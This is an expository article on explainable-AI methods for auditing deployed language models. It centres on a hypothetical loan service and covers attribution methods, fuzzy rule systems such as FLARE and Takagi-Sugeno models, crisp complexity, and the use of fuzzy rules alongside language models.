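# Explainable AI methods for auditing deployed language models: fuzzy logic, Shapley values and their alternatives

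## Explanation methods and the questions an audit asks

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a given output, or how it behaves in general. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker et al., 2025) traces the field back to expert systems, programs that reasoned from explicit rules. Deep neural networks made the problem harder because what they learn is stored in millions or billions of numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are among the largest of these networks.

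Companies now build language models into services that affect people's lives, and those services need audits. An audit examines a system to learn whether it behaves as it should, and the auditor must justify the findings. The auditor may work for the company, a regulator or a university. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes a system's properties. An audit can involve both, and explanation methods can serve both. For example, an auditor may want to test a company's claim that its service ignores a customer's address, or may have no claim to test and want to know what drives the service's answers.

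### How a language model produces an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but one twelve-word German title in the textbook breaks into 27 tokens.

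Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The program replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, using weights that training has already fixed. Out of the last layer comes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

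Here *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words, in which "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

The program then samples one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special token that ends the reply. An operator can remove this randomness by having the program always choose the most probable token, which is equivalent to a temperature of zero. In theory, the same prompt then always gives the same reply. Replies from commercial services can still vary, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by the AI company Thinking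 Machines.

"The output" can mean either the generated text or the probabilities behind it, and an auditor has to decide which to explain. A reply that sounds certain may have been sampled from several almost equally likely alternatives. The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* suggests treating a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 200,000 of them for OpenAI's GPT-5. The investigator picks one token and explains its probability. In the post's example, the most likely next token after the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is "No", at about 36%, and the investigator tries to explain which parts of the question raised or lowered that probability.

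A deployed language model is a model in use as part of a service, together with the instructions, software and settings that surround it. Almost everyone who uses a language model uses it in this form. The company that runs the service writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before the user's text without showing the user. The software may also fetch documents and add them to the text, or let the model call other programs such as a database. The company also chooses the temperature and the version of the model.

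### A loan service

In a hypothetical example, a lender passes every loan application to a language model. The applicant enters an income, existing debts and a postcode. The lender's software puts these into a standard form, below a system prompt that sets out the lending policy. The model returns a recommendation to approve or refuse, with a sentence of reasons, and a loan officer usually follows the recommendation.

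The lender uses the postcode to help confirm who the applicant is. But postcodes also indicate something about a neighbourhood's wealth and ethnic make-up, so a model could treat people differently by ethnicity even if ethnicity isn't on the form. Factors that stand in for another in this way are called proxies.

Researchers have built systems similar to this service in order to audit them. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four openly available language models real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They used a system message to instruct each model to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant. The next message listed nine standard reasons for refusal and the details of the application, including income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. It also gave the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority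 share of the neighbourhood's population. The model had to answer in a fixed two-line format, with one line for the decision and one for the reasons.

The models received each of the 8,373 applications in two versions. One kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other replaced the two neighbourhood facts with those of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Everything about the applicant stayed the same, and the models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a difference between the two answers.

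### What an explanation is, and when it is faithful

The loan officer's sentence of reasons is one of several kinds of explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) works with three: highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered; free-text explanations; and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. Highlights usually rest on attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. An input of *n* tokens gets *n* scores, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). On the loan form, the parts could instead be the three fields. Other methods produce if-then rules, or labels for patterns inside the network.

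An explanation of any form can be convincing and wrong. Suppose the model refuses a loan applicant and gives heavy debt as the reason. A loan officer will find that sensible, but if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, the explanation is plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the model's output. Sun distinguishes it from plausibility and from utility, which is how much an explanation helps someone with a concrete task.

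Researchers can't directly observe what "actually determined" an output, so they need a stand-in that they can measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical one, which counts an explanation as faithful if it helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar inputs. To test this, observers see the model's answer with or without its explanation and predict what the model will do in a slightly altered case. The explanations pass if they make the predictions more accurate. For example, an observer who reads that the loan service refused an applicant because of debt would expect it to approve the same applicant without the debt.

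This definition concerns the model's behaviour, while Sun's is stricter because it concerns the reasoning process inside the model. An explanation might predict the answers well and still misdescribe the calculation that leads to them. The behavioural standard may well be enough for a complaint about one refused loan, but it looks weaker when the auditor worries that the model will act differently in circumstances unlike any in the test. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an explanation can be correct and still too coarse to be informative.

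Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of one applicant. A global explanation describes behaviour over many inputs, such as all the applications a lender receives. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) say the choice depends on the reader. A doctor diagnosing one patient wants a local explanation, while an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race wants a global one.

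### Models readable by design

Some models need no separate explanation. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce one that estimates the risk of stroke for people with an irregular heartbeat. It is a list of seven if-then statements derived from the records of 12,586 patients. A patient over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body has an estimated risk of 58.9%; if that condition does not apply, the reader moves to the next line, and so on down to a default. Anyone can follow the list by hand for any patient. In the terms of *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), which uses a small decision tree as its example, such a model is its own global explanation.

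A lender could write its policy as such a list and do without the language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that large language models have no known version that is readable by design, so a lender that uses one has to rely on post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method to a finished model. One common method is to fit a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates the complex one. Any post-hoc method adds a source of error that the stroke list avoids by being its own explanation. A surrogate may misrepresent the model it imitates, so investigators always need to check its faithfulness.

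Many writers call readable models "interpretable" and use "explainable" for models that need a separate method. Others treat the two words as synonyms.

### What the auditor can reach

Every post-hoc method needs some access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers the network computes while processing an input) and the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if one of those numbers changed slightly. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of grey-box access between the two, such as a service that reveals token probabilities but not weights, activations or gradients. They also add outside-the-box access, which covers information about how people built and run the system, such as training data, documentation,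 source code and the company's own test results.

Methods that need only inputs and outputs work on any kind of model, so the literature calls them model-agnostic. They also examine the system being audited. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about that specific system.

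An auditor of a deployed model tends to have access to only part of the system. The lender in the example knows its system prompt and the form it fills in, but it may rent the model from a developer that keeps the weights private. An auditor hired by the lender could then read the full instructions but not inspect the network. If the lender uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, an outside researcher can inspect the network but doesn't know the instructions.

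### Four audit questions

What an auditor wants to know about such a service comes down to four questions.

- Dependence: did this output depend on a given factor?
- Rule: what rule governs outputs across cases?
- Discovery: is there a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to look for?
- Persistence: will the finding still hold when the service changes?

A refused applicant who suspects that their postcode affected the decision is asking about dependence. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) addresses the general form of this question, which is how a model's answers depend on each input token. The person asking names the factor, and the answer is local, meaning that it applies to that particular case. Dependence can also be a matter of degree. For example, a different postcode might leave the recommendation at "refuse" but make approval much more likely.

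A regulator is more likely to care about the rule, and wants to compare the lender's written policy with the one the model applies in practice, perhaps something like "refuse when debt is high for the income, except in certain postcodes". Local answers can help. Agarwal and colleagues sort their pairs of applications into four groups: both versions refused, both approved, only the minority-area version refused, and only the White-area version refused. A statistical test then compares the last two groups, which should be about the same size if the model ignores the neighbourhood. This comparison reveals a tendency over thousands of cases, but describing the rule that produces it requires a global explanation.

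Dependence and rule both start from factors that someone has named. An auditor of the loan service would name income, debt and postcode, because they are on the form. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a factor such a list omits. Two loan requests ask for the same sum, $73,937, for a holiday. One is chatty ("I've been pretty good about handling my money") and the other is formal. The model rejects the chatty request and approves the formal one, and the reasoning quoted for each decision covers the holiday and the applicant's finances but not style. Auditors who test only the fields on the form will miss the effect of style. Casper and colleagues note that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators must rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, and the bias in that choice carries over into their conclusions.

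An auditor can sometimes discover a problem in a readable model by reading it. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and, unlike a language model, had a separate curve for each factor. Researchers who inspected the model found that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the hospital data, patients with asthma had survived more often because they received aggressive care, so a hospital that relied on the model would have given them lower priority.

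The question of persistence arises because the lender may rewrite its system prompt, or the developer may replace the model with a newer version. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the companies that develop the most capable models, warns that an assessment made at a single point in time can quickly become outdated or incomplete, and recommends continuing assessment. A lender that uses another company's model has to deal with the developer's changes as well as its own.

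### The families of methods

Several families of methods produce attributions. Removal tests delete, mask or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. Local approximations fit a small surrogate model around a single case, and gradient methods compute scores from the network's gradients. Fuzzy rules are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, so that an income can be "low" to a degree. Other methods take the model's own words as the explanation or look for meaningful patterns in its activations. Tracing methods examine the training data. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, TracIn, which estimates the influence of individual training examples by tracking their effect on the model's parameters during training.

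The table matches each family of methods with the question it mainly addresses. It has no row for persistence, because an explanation describes the service as it was when the auditor examined it. The auditor can find out whether a result still holds after a change by running the method again.

| Family | Input needed | Form of output | Audit question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | Many inputs with their outputs | A list of if-then rules | Rule |
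| Shapley values | Outputs for many combinations of input parts, preferably with probabilities | A score for each part | Dependence |
| Removal tests and local approximations | Outputs for altered versions of one input | Scores, or a small local model | Dependence |
| Gradients | White-box access | A score for each token | Dependence |
| The model's own explanations | The text of its replies | Sentences or reasoning steps | Dependence; sometimes rule |
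| Reading internals | Weights and activations | Labelled patterns inside the network | Discovery; dependence |
| Tracing training data | Training data and a record of training | A list of influential examples | Discovery, by way of a behaviour's origin |

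## Fuzzy logic: rules with degrees of truth

A lender that writes its lending policy as if-then rules has to define a low income. If it sets the cutoff at 30,000 a year, the low-income rule applies to an applicant who earns 29,990 but not to one who earns 30,010, though a loan officer would treat the two alike. Fuzzy logic replaces the cutoff with a gradual transition, so the rule applies to a lesser degree as income rises.

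### Fuzzy sets

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced a way to describe classes with no sharp boundary, such as tall men. A fuzzy set has a membership function, which gives every object a degree of membership from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggests a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls such a function precise but subjective, since another person could reasonably choose other values. An ordinary set, called crisp in fuzzy logic, is the special case in which every degree is 0 or 1.

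For the loan service, with *x* as income in thousands and *d* as the share of income that goes on debts, two membership functions might be:

low(*x*) = 1 up to 20; (40 − *x*) / 20 between 20 and 40; 0 above 40

high(*d*) = 0 up to 0.3; (*d* − 0.3) / 0.3 between 0.3 and 0.6; 1 above 0.6

An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt ratio of 0.45 has a low income to degree 12/20 = 0.6 and a high debt ratio to degree 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

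Zadeh also extended the basic operations of logic to degrees. If *a* and *b* are the degrees of two statements, then:

NOT: 1 − *a*

AND: the smaller of *a* and *b*

OR: the larger of *a* and *b*

When every degree is 0 or 1, these operations give the same answers as ordinary logic. For the applicant above, "income is not low" holds to degree 0.4, "income is low and debt is high" to degree 0.5, and "income is low or debt is high" to degree 0.6.

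The degree 0.6 describes how well the word "low" fits a known income of 28. It is not a 60% chance that the income is low. Zadeh writes that fuzzy sets are "completely nonstatistical in nature", and their degrees combine differently from probabilities. The probability that an income is both low and not low is zero, whereas the fuzzy AND gives the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.4. Fuzzy logic allows this because a middling income partly fits both descriptions. The probability that two events both happen also depends on how they are related. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of both can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, whereas the fuzzy AND of those two numbers is always 0.5.

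### From rules to an output

The lender now adds two rules:

Rule 1: IF income is low AND debt is high, THEN risk is 0.9.

Rule 2: IF income is not low, THEN risk is 0.2.

A rule "fires" to the degree that its conditions hold. For this applicant, rule 1 fires at 0.5, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5, and rule 2 fires at 0.4. The system then averages the two risks, using the firing degrees as weights:

risk = (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.53 / 0.9 ≈ 0.59

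The rules that fired explain this output. Rule 1 supplies 0.50 of the 0.59 risk and rule 2 supplies the other 0.09. Debt limits how strongly rule 1 fires, because its degree of truth, 0.5, is the smaller of the rule's two. If the applicant paid off enough debt to bring the ratio down to 0.3, rule 1 would not fire and the risk would fall to 0.2. The explanation is faithful by construction because it consists of the rules that computed the output. This holds only if the fuzzy system makes the decision, since rules fitted to a language model's decisions are only a surrogate for the model.

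The wording of the two rules doesn't fully determine the output, which also depends on how AND is calculated. *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* (Babuška, 2010), a course book from Delft University of Technology, lists three common versions. For the same applicant, Zadeh's minimum gives a risk of 0.59. Multiplying the degrees makes rule 1 fire at 0.3 and gives a risk of 0.50. The third version, named after the logician Łukasiewicz, adds the degrees and subtracts 1, with a floor of zero, so rule 1 fires at 0.1 and the risk is 0.34. Babuška says the right choice depends on the meaning of the conditions. Stating a condition twice, for instance, weakens a rule under multiplication but not under the minimum. An auditor who receives a list of fuzzy rules therefore also needs the membership functions and the version of AND.

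The lender's system is the simplest kind of Takagi-Sugeno model. Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, let each rule end in a linear equation, and applied the method to water cleaning and steel-making. Rule 1 might then end in "risk is 0.6 + 0.6 × debt ratio", which comes to 0.87 for this applicant. With *K* rules, where rule *i* fires to degree βᵢ and its equation gives *y*ᵢ, the output is:

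*y* = Σᵢ βᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σᵢ βᵢ

Such a model can follow a complicated curve with few rules, because each equation only has to be right in its own region and the weights blend neighbouring equations. However, a reader has to follow a changing mixture of equations. Riid and Rüstern (2005), in *Identification of Numerically Accurate First-Order Takagi-Sugeno Systems with Interpretable Local Models*, try to make these models interpretable by keeping a readable main model and adding a second model to correct its output. They describe the second model as essentially a black box.

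The older Mamdani form uses words in both the condition and the conclusion of a rule, as in "if income is low and debt is high, then risk is high". It came out of engineering. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1999, reprinted from 1975), Mamdani and Assilian turned a human operator's rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. The controller worked far better than they had expected.

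The conclusion of a Mamdani rule is a fuzzy set, so the system needs extra steps to produce a number. Babuška illustrates them with a burner and three rules: if the flow rate is low, heating power is low; if it is OK, power is high; if it is high, power is low. Suppose the flow rate is 1 on his scale of 0 to 3.

1. Find how far each rule fires. A flow of 1 is low to degree 0.6, OK to degree 0.4 and high to degree 0.
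2. Cap each rule's output set at that degree. At 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 watts, "low power" has degrees 1, 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, which the cap of 0.6 reduces to 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0. "High power" has degrees 0, 0, 0.3, 0.9 and 1, and the cap of 0.4 leaves 0, 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4.
3. Combine the sets by taking the largest degree at each wattage: 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4.
4. Turn the combined set into one number. The usual way is to take its centre of gravity, the average wattage weighted by degree, which is 115 / 2.6, or about 44 watts.

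### Learning rules from data

Mamdani and Assilian started from rules that an operator could state. When nobody can state the rules, a program has to learn them from examples. Jang (1993) showed how to do this with ANFIS (adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system), which arranges a fuzzy system as a network and trains it somewhat like a neural network. Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the membership functions fixed, which makes the output depend linearly on the numbers in the rules' conclusions, so ordinary least squares can find the best values directly. The second uses gradient descent to shift the membership functions a little to reduce the error.

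This procedure tunes rules whose conditions someone has already chosen. Learning which conditions a rule should have is harder, because a rule tests either income or debt, and a gradient needs intermediate values between the two. Later rule learners avoid this problem by training with a smooth approximation of the rules. In one technique, gradient grafting, the program predicts with the actual rules, then uses a smooth mixture of all the conditions each rule might have used to work out how to improve the rules.

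Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, compared these techniques and built a new learner, FLARE, from what they found. FLARE has a different final step from the Takagi-Sugeno average. Each rule carries positive or negative points for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest total wins:

score of answer *c* = *b*_c + Σᵣ *w*_rc × *T*ᵣ

Here *b*_c is a starting score, *T*ᵣ is the degree to which rule *r* holds and *w*_rc is the number of points rule *r* gives answer *c*. FLARE combines conditions with AND by multiplying their degrees of truth. Most of its rules have a single condition, and none has more than three.

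FLARE was tested on 42 standard datasets using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. After tuning, FLARE averaged 77.67. Random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees, too many for a person to read together, averaged 77.80, and the best gradient-boosted trees averaged 78.78. RuleFit, the next best method in the paper's group of rule and tree learners, reached 74.40. The gap between FLARE and the boosted trees was wider on a second benchmark.

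With default settings, FLARE scored 77.24 using about 269 rules, which is a long list to read. A small version with about 33 rules scored 74.00.

The paper prints one complete small model, which has 35 rules and predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Positive points favour the lower income band. For example, the data include a 27-year-old unmarried woman with a master's degree who works 40 hours a week. Her score starts at −1.13. Not living in a family household adds 1.79, and being "young", which is true of her to degree 0.92, adds 1.04. Her postgraduate education subtracts 0.73, and being female adds 0.33. A few other rules together add about 1 point. The remaining 28 rules each hold to a degree of at most 0.10, but together they add 0.47. The total is 2.85, so the model predicts that she is in the lower band.

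An auditor could tell from this list, without running a test, that the model uses race and sex. Besides the rule for women, one rule adds 0.57 towards the lower band for people recorded as Black, and another favours the higher band for people who are well educated, married and White. Deleting those rules would still leave a proxy for sex, because another rule takes off 0.64 points for being a "wife", which favours the higher band. A readable model can therefore still contain proxies, but an auditor can see them by reading the rules.

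Good predictions don't show that a learner has found the right rules. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took the conditions from 30 random trees, without searching for better ones, and fitted only the weights of the resulting rules. This scored 72.24, while the four published gradient-trained learners they examined in the same part of the study scored between 57.89 and 67.00. They then made artificial data in which they knew the true rule for each answer. One version of FLARE predicted the answers perfectly with or without searching for conditions, but it contained a rule that exactly matched the true one in 90% of cases with the search and 42% without it. An auditor who wants to know what rule a lender applies therefore can't assume that a list of rules contains it, even if the list reproduces every decision in the data.

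The way training uses the smooth stand-in for the rules also matters. When the researchers trained a small FLARE model entirely in its smooth form and extracted the actual rules only at the end, its score fell by 8.43 points. The extracted rules were a poor approximation of the trained smooth model.

### Are fuzzy systems readable?

Advocates call fuzzy systems interpretable because the rules use ordinary words. The lender's two rules are readable, but they don't cover every applicant. Neither rule fires for an applicant with an income of 15 and a debt ratio of 0.2, so the formula for the risk becomes zero divided by zero. The systematic way to close such gaps is to write a rule for every combination of terms, but the number of combinations is the product of the number of terms for each input. Ten inputs with three terms each, such as low, medium and high, need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, which is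 too many for anyone to read.

One reply is that most of these rules are unnecessary, because a rule that mentions only income covers every value of the other nine inputs, so a sparse set of short rules can cover the whole space. FLARE's small version works this way, with an average of 1.4 conditions per rule, and its starting score gives it an answer even if no rule fires. Babuška describes another solution, chaining smaller sets of rules. Three inputs with five terms each need 125 rules, but if two of the inputs first feed into an intermediate quantity, two sets of 25 are enough. The designer then has to invent membership functions for the intermediate quantity, and can't check them directly if there is no data on its value.

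The labels are a second weak point, because training moves the membership functions to reduce the error but leaves their labels the same. Suppose training stretches the lender's "low income" so that it falls to zero at 70 instead of 40. An income of 55 is now low to degree 0.3. The wording of Rule 1 is unchanged, but the rule now applies to people whom no loan officer would call poor. In the printed census model, a "high" capital gain adds 3.42 points towards the lower income band, and a "very high" one subtracts 3.94. A reader can't make sense of that without knowing what figures the two labels stand for.

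FLARE limits the drift by keeping the labels for each input in order and covering its whole range, making their degrees sum to one, and using the same set in every rule. A lender could also fix the boundaries by hand. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since a version of FLARE with fixed boundaries and somewhat simpler rules scored 0.49 points below the full one. Fixed boundaries don't guarantee that users will understand the labels, though. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, concede that labels may be hard to interpret when there are many of them or when users don't know the vocabulary.

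The most serious difficulty is that several rules fire at once, so no single rule accounts for the output. Even when each rule is clear by itself, readers may misjudge what it does when it is combined with others. Babuška gives the example of a motor controller with two rules that make the current rise steadily with the input. An engineer adds a third to prevent small currents, which waste energy without overcoming friction. Under Mamdani inference, the new rule distorts the output even where the first rule holds most strongly, and the controller still produces small currents.

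A designer can avoid this by letting one rule decide. The system uses only the rule that fires most strongly, so every output has a one-line explanation. FRR, an earlier gradient-trained learner, works this way and aims for very small sets of rules. For the applicant with an income of 28,000, rule 1 fires most strongly, at 0.5 against 0.4, so the risk is 0.9 rather than the weighted average of 0.59. But this method brings back the sharp cutoff that fuzzy logic was meant to remove. At the same debt ratio, an income of 29,990 gives a risk of 0.9 and an income of 30,010 gives 0.2.

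One compromise is to count only the rules that contribute most to each decision. In FLARE, keeping the ten largest contributions lowered performance by one point on average, with most of the loss on problems with many possible answers. The loss was 0.32 points on problems with only two, such as whether to approve or refuse a loan. A lender might therefore accept the loss from using ten rules, though ten is still rather a lot for a refused applicant to follow.

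### Counting the equivalent crisp rules

A short list of fuzzy rules can divide cases in a complicated way. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues measure this "crisp complexity" by translating a fuzzy system into crisp rules that make identical decisions, then counting those rules. Their method covers systems in which a single rule decides each case, and it starts by finding which rules can fire together and for which inputs.

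Suppose the lender lets one rule decide, refusing the loan when rule 1 wins and approving it when rule 2 does. The two fuzzy rules become four crisp ones:

- If income is at most 20 and the debt ratio is above 0.3, refuse.
- If income is between 20 and 40, the debt ratio is above 0.3 and rule 1 fires at least as strongly as rule 2, refuse.
- If income and debt are in those same ranges but rule 2 fires more strongly, approve.
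- If income is 40 or more, or is above 20 with a debt ratio of at most 0.3, approve.

Two fuzzy rules can produce at most four crisp rules. With *N* fuzzy rules, any group might fire together for some input, and a group of *i* rules needs up to *i* crisp ones. The maximum is therefore *N* × 2^(*N*−1), or 5,120 for ten rules. Real systems usually stay well below the maximum, but the count can still be large. The table compares fuzzy systems with three terms per input and at most ten rules with RIPPER, a long-established learner of crisp rules.

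| Dataset | Fuzzy rules | Equivalent crisp rules | Fuzzy accuracy | RIPPER rules | RIPPER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 5 | 16 | 98% | 3 | 94% |
| Australian credit applications | 5 | 63 | 82% | 4 | 86% |
| Telescope signals | 6 | 143 | 81% | 27 | 85% |
| Vehicle outlines | 8 | 686 | 44% | 16 | 68% |

Five fuzzy rules are equivalent to 16 crisp rules for the flowers and 63 for the credit applications, so the number of fuzzy rules is a poor guide to how complicated the decisions are. RIPPER was also more accurate than the fuzzy systems on three of the four datasets, with far fewer crisp rules. This comparison is slightly unfair to the fuzzy systems, since they were not trained to keep the crisp count low. On the telescope signals, an ordinary decision tree needed 1,336 rules to match the fuzzy system's 81% accuracy.

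The count may understate the difficulty, because some of the crisp rules still depend on whether one fuzzy rule fires more strongly than another. Many of the regions also have awkward shapes. If each rule has to cover a plain box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, the 686 rules for the vehicle outlines become 104,102. Crisp complexity does let an auditor fairly compare two fuzzy systems that use different labels, which a simple count of their rules does not. Neither this study nor the one on FLARE tested with readers whether a system with a lower count is any easier to understand.

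## Using fuzzy rules on language models

The rules in a fuzzy system explain its output because the system uses them to compute it. A language model computes its output from billions of weights, so an investigator has to connect fuzzy rules to it in another way. The rules can produce a decision that the language model then puts into words. They can approximate the decisions a language model makes. Or they can grade the model's replies for qualities that come in degrees, such as how misleading a reply is.

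### The rules decide and the language model writes

The lender could use fuzzy rules about income and debt, instead of its language model, to make the lending decision. The model would then receive the rules that fired and write the sentence of reasons. Perez-Ferreiro, Catala and colleagues built a similar system at CiTIUS, a research centre of the University of Santiago de Compostela, to explain diagnoses of heart disease and diabetes. They describe it in *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* (2025).

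The team trained decision trees on patient data and converted them into fuzzy rules. A separate program uses templates to explain the rules' results in plain language. When a user asks a question, the language model checks step by step whether this program could help and, if not, whether a small set of hand-picked documents could. It answers without these sources only if neither seems useful.

The team compared the method with a language model that did the same task without guidance and with one that had a few example explanations. The test used 5,475 heart disease cases and 7,070 diabetes cases that were not used to build the rules. To count possible hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis, the team searched each explanation for words that contradicted the patient's record, such as "male" in an explanation about a woman. The averages below come from the team's summary for ESTYLF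 (2025), the Spanish conference on fuzzy logic.

| Condition | Guidance for the language model | Possible hallucinations per explanation | Length (no guidance = 100) | Accuracy of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Fuzzy rules and documents | 1.22 | 29 | 71.3% |
| Heart disease | A few examples | 1.74 | 43 | 62.6% |
| Heart disease | None | 1.91 | 100 | 58.2% |
| Diabetes | Fuzzy rules and documents | 1.31 | 26 | 67.5% |
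| Diabetes | A few examples | 1.77 | 45 | 64.1% |
| Diabetes | None | 1.69 | 100 | 58.7% |

Compared with the unguided model, the fuzzy system had 36% fewer possible hallucinations for heart disease and 23% fewer for diabetes. Perez-Ferreiro and colleagues checked the differences with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare results on the same patients, and found p-values below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But with thousands of patients, even a small difference would be statistically significant, and the average explanation still contained more than one possible error. Part of the improvement may come from brevity, since a shorter text has less room for errors. Relative to their length, the fuzzy system's explanations had about twice as many possible hallucinations as the unguided model's for heart disease, and three times as many for diabetes.

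Another concern for an auditor is that the word search doesn't test faithfulness, because it compares the explanation with the patient's record rather than with the rules that fired. If a rule about blood pressure decided the case but the explanation gives the patient's age as the reason, the explanation still passes as long as the age is correct. The team reports that the full system was almost exactly as accurate as the fuzzy rules alone, and takes this as a sign that the language model follows the rules' conclusions. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because two systems can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual patients.

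The auditor can get around this by having the software save the rules that fired in each case. These rules are the actual reason for the decision, and anyone can check the prose against them. The log should also record whether the language model consulted the rules, since in this design it can answer without them.

Readers' approval can't replace such a check. *Virtual Assistant supported by Fusion of Fuzzy Rule-based Explainers*, also from CiTIUS, compared four ways of merging the explanations from two sets of fuzzy rules and collected 48 valid questionnaires. The winning version presented the conditions shared by both sets of rules as the main factors, and the others as supporting evidence. Most participants found it trustworthy, useful and natural. This format is easy to follow, but the shared conditions don't necessarily have the most effect on the diagnosis.

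Automatic scores for writing quality have limits too. Casalino, Castellano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Expressive Power of Large Language Models in Neuro-Fuzzy System Explainability*, used language models to explain in words the rules of a system that detects epileptic seizures. They concluded that such scores miss much of what makes an explanation good, and that the choice of model and prompt matters a great deal. A lender that switches language models would have to recheck the wording, even if the rules stay the same.

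The explanation is faithful by construction only if ordinary software runs the fuzzy rules. A language model given the rules in its system prompt may not apply them correctly. *Fuzzy logic in large language models* (Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand, 2026), a review of 70 studies, describes an experiment that gave six language models an old fuzzy-inference benchmark. Only one carried out the rules correctly throughout, and the experimenter identified seven kinds of failure.

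### Rules that imitate the model

All of this concerns a redesigned service. The auditor of the original loan service faces a language model that makes the decisions itself, and there fuzzy rules can only be a surrogate. *Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes techniques that extract rules neuron by neuron from those that treat the whole network as a black box, and from mixtures of the two. With only black-box access, the auditor would:

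1. Send the service several thousand applications and record each recommendation, or the probability of "approve" if the service reveals it.
2. Train a fuzzy rule learner to predict those recommendations from the income, debt ratio and postcode.
3. Send new applications and measure how often the rules and the model agree.

The surrogate's fidelity is the rate at which its answers agree with the model's. Fidelity differs from accuracy because the surrogate should reproduce the model's answers even when they are wrong.

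A good argument for making these rules fuzzy is that the model's probability of approval may fall gradually as debt rises. A crisp rule that refuses everyone above a debt ratio of 0.43 would then wrongly suggest a sudden change. *Fuzzy Rule Based Explainer Systems for Deep Neural Networks* adds that linguistic labels resemble the way people think and that fuzzy variables cover cases more smoothly and widely. RuleSHAP, a method for extracting rules from language models, uses crisp rules instead.

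Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules*, tried to explain part of CLIP, a network that turns a text or an image into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. CLIP doesn't write replies, but language models also represent text as lists of numbers, so the difficulties of explaining them are likely to be similar.

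The researchers computed an embedding for each text in a collection and used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into three or four groups. They then scored every text for positivity, negativity, subjectivity and polarity, and divided each score into low, medium and high. Finally, they searched for fuzzy rules that predict a text's group from its scores, such as "if positivity is high and subjectivity is low, then group 2". They allowed at most 15 rules, with at most three conditions each.

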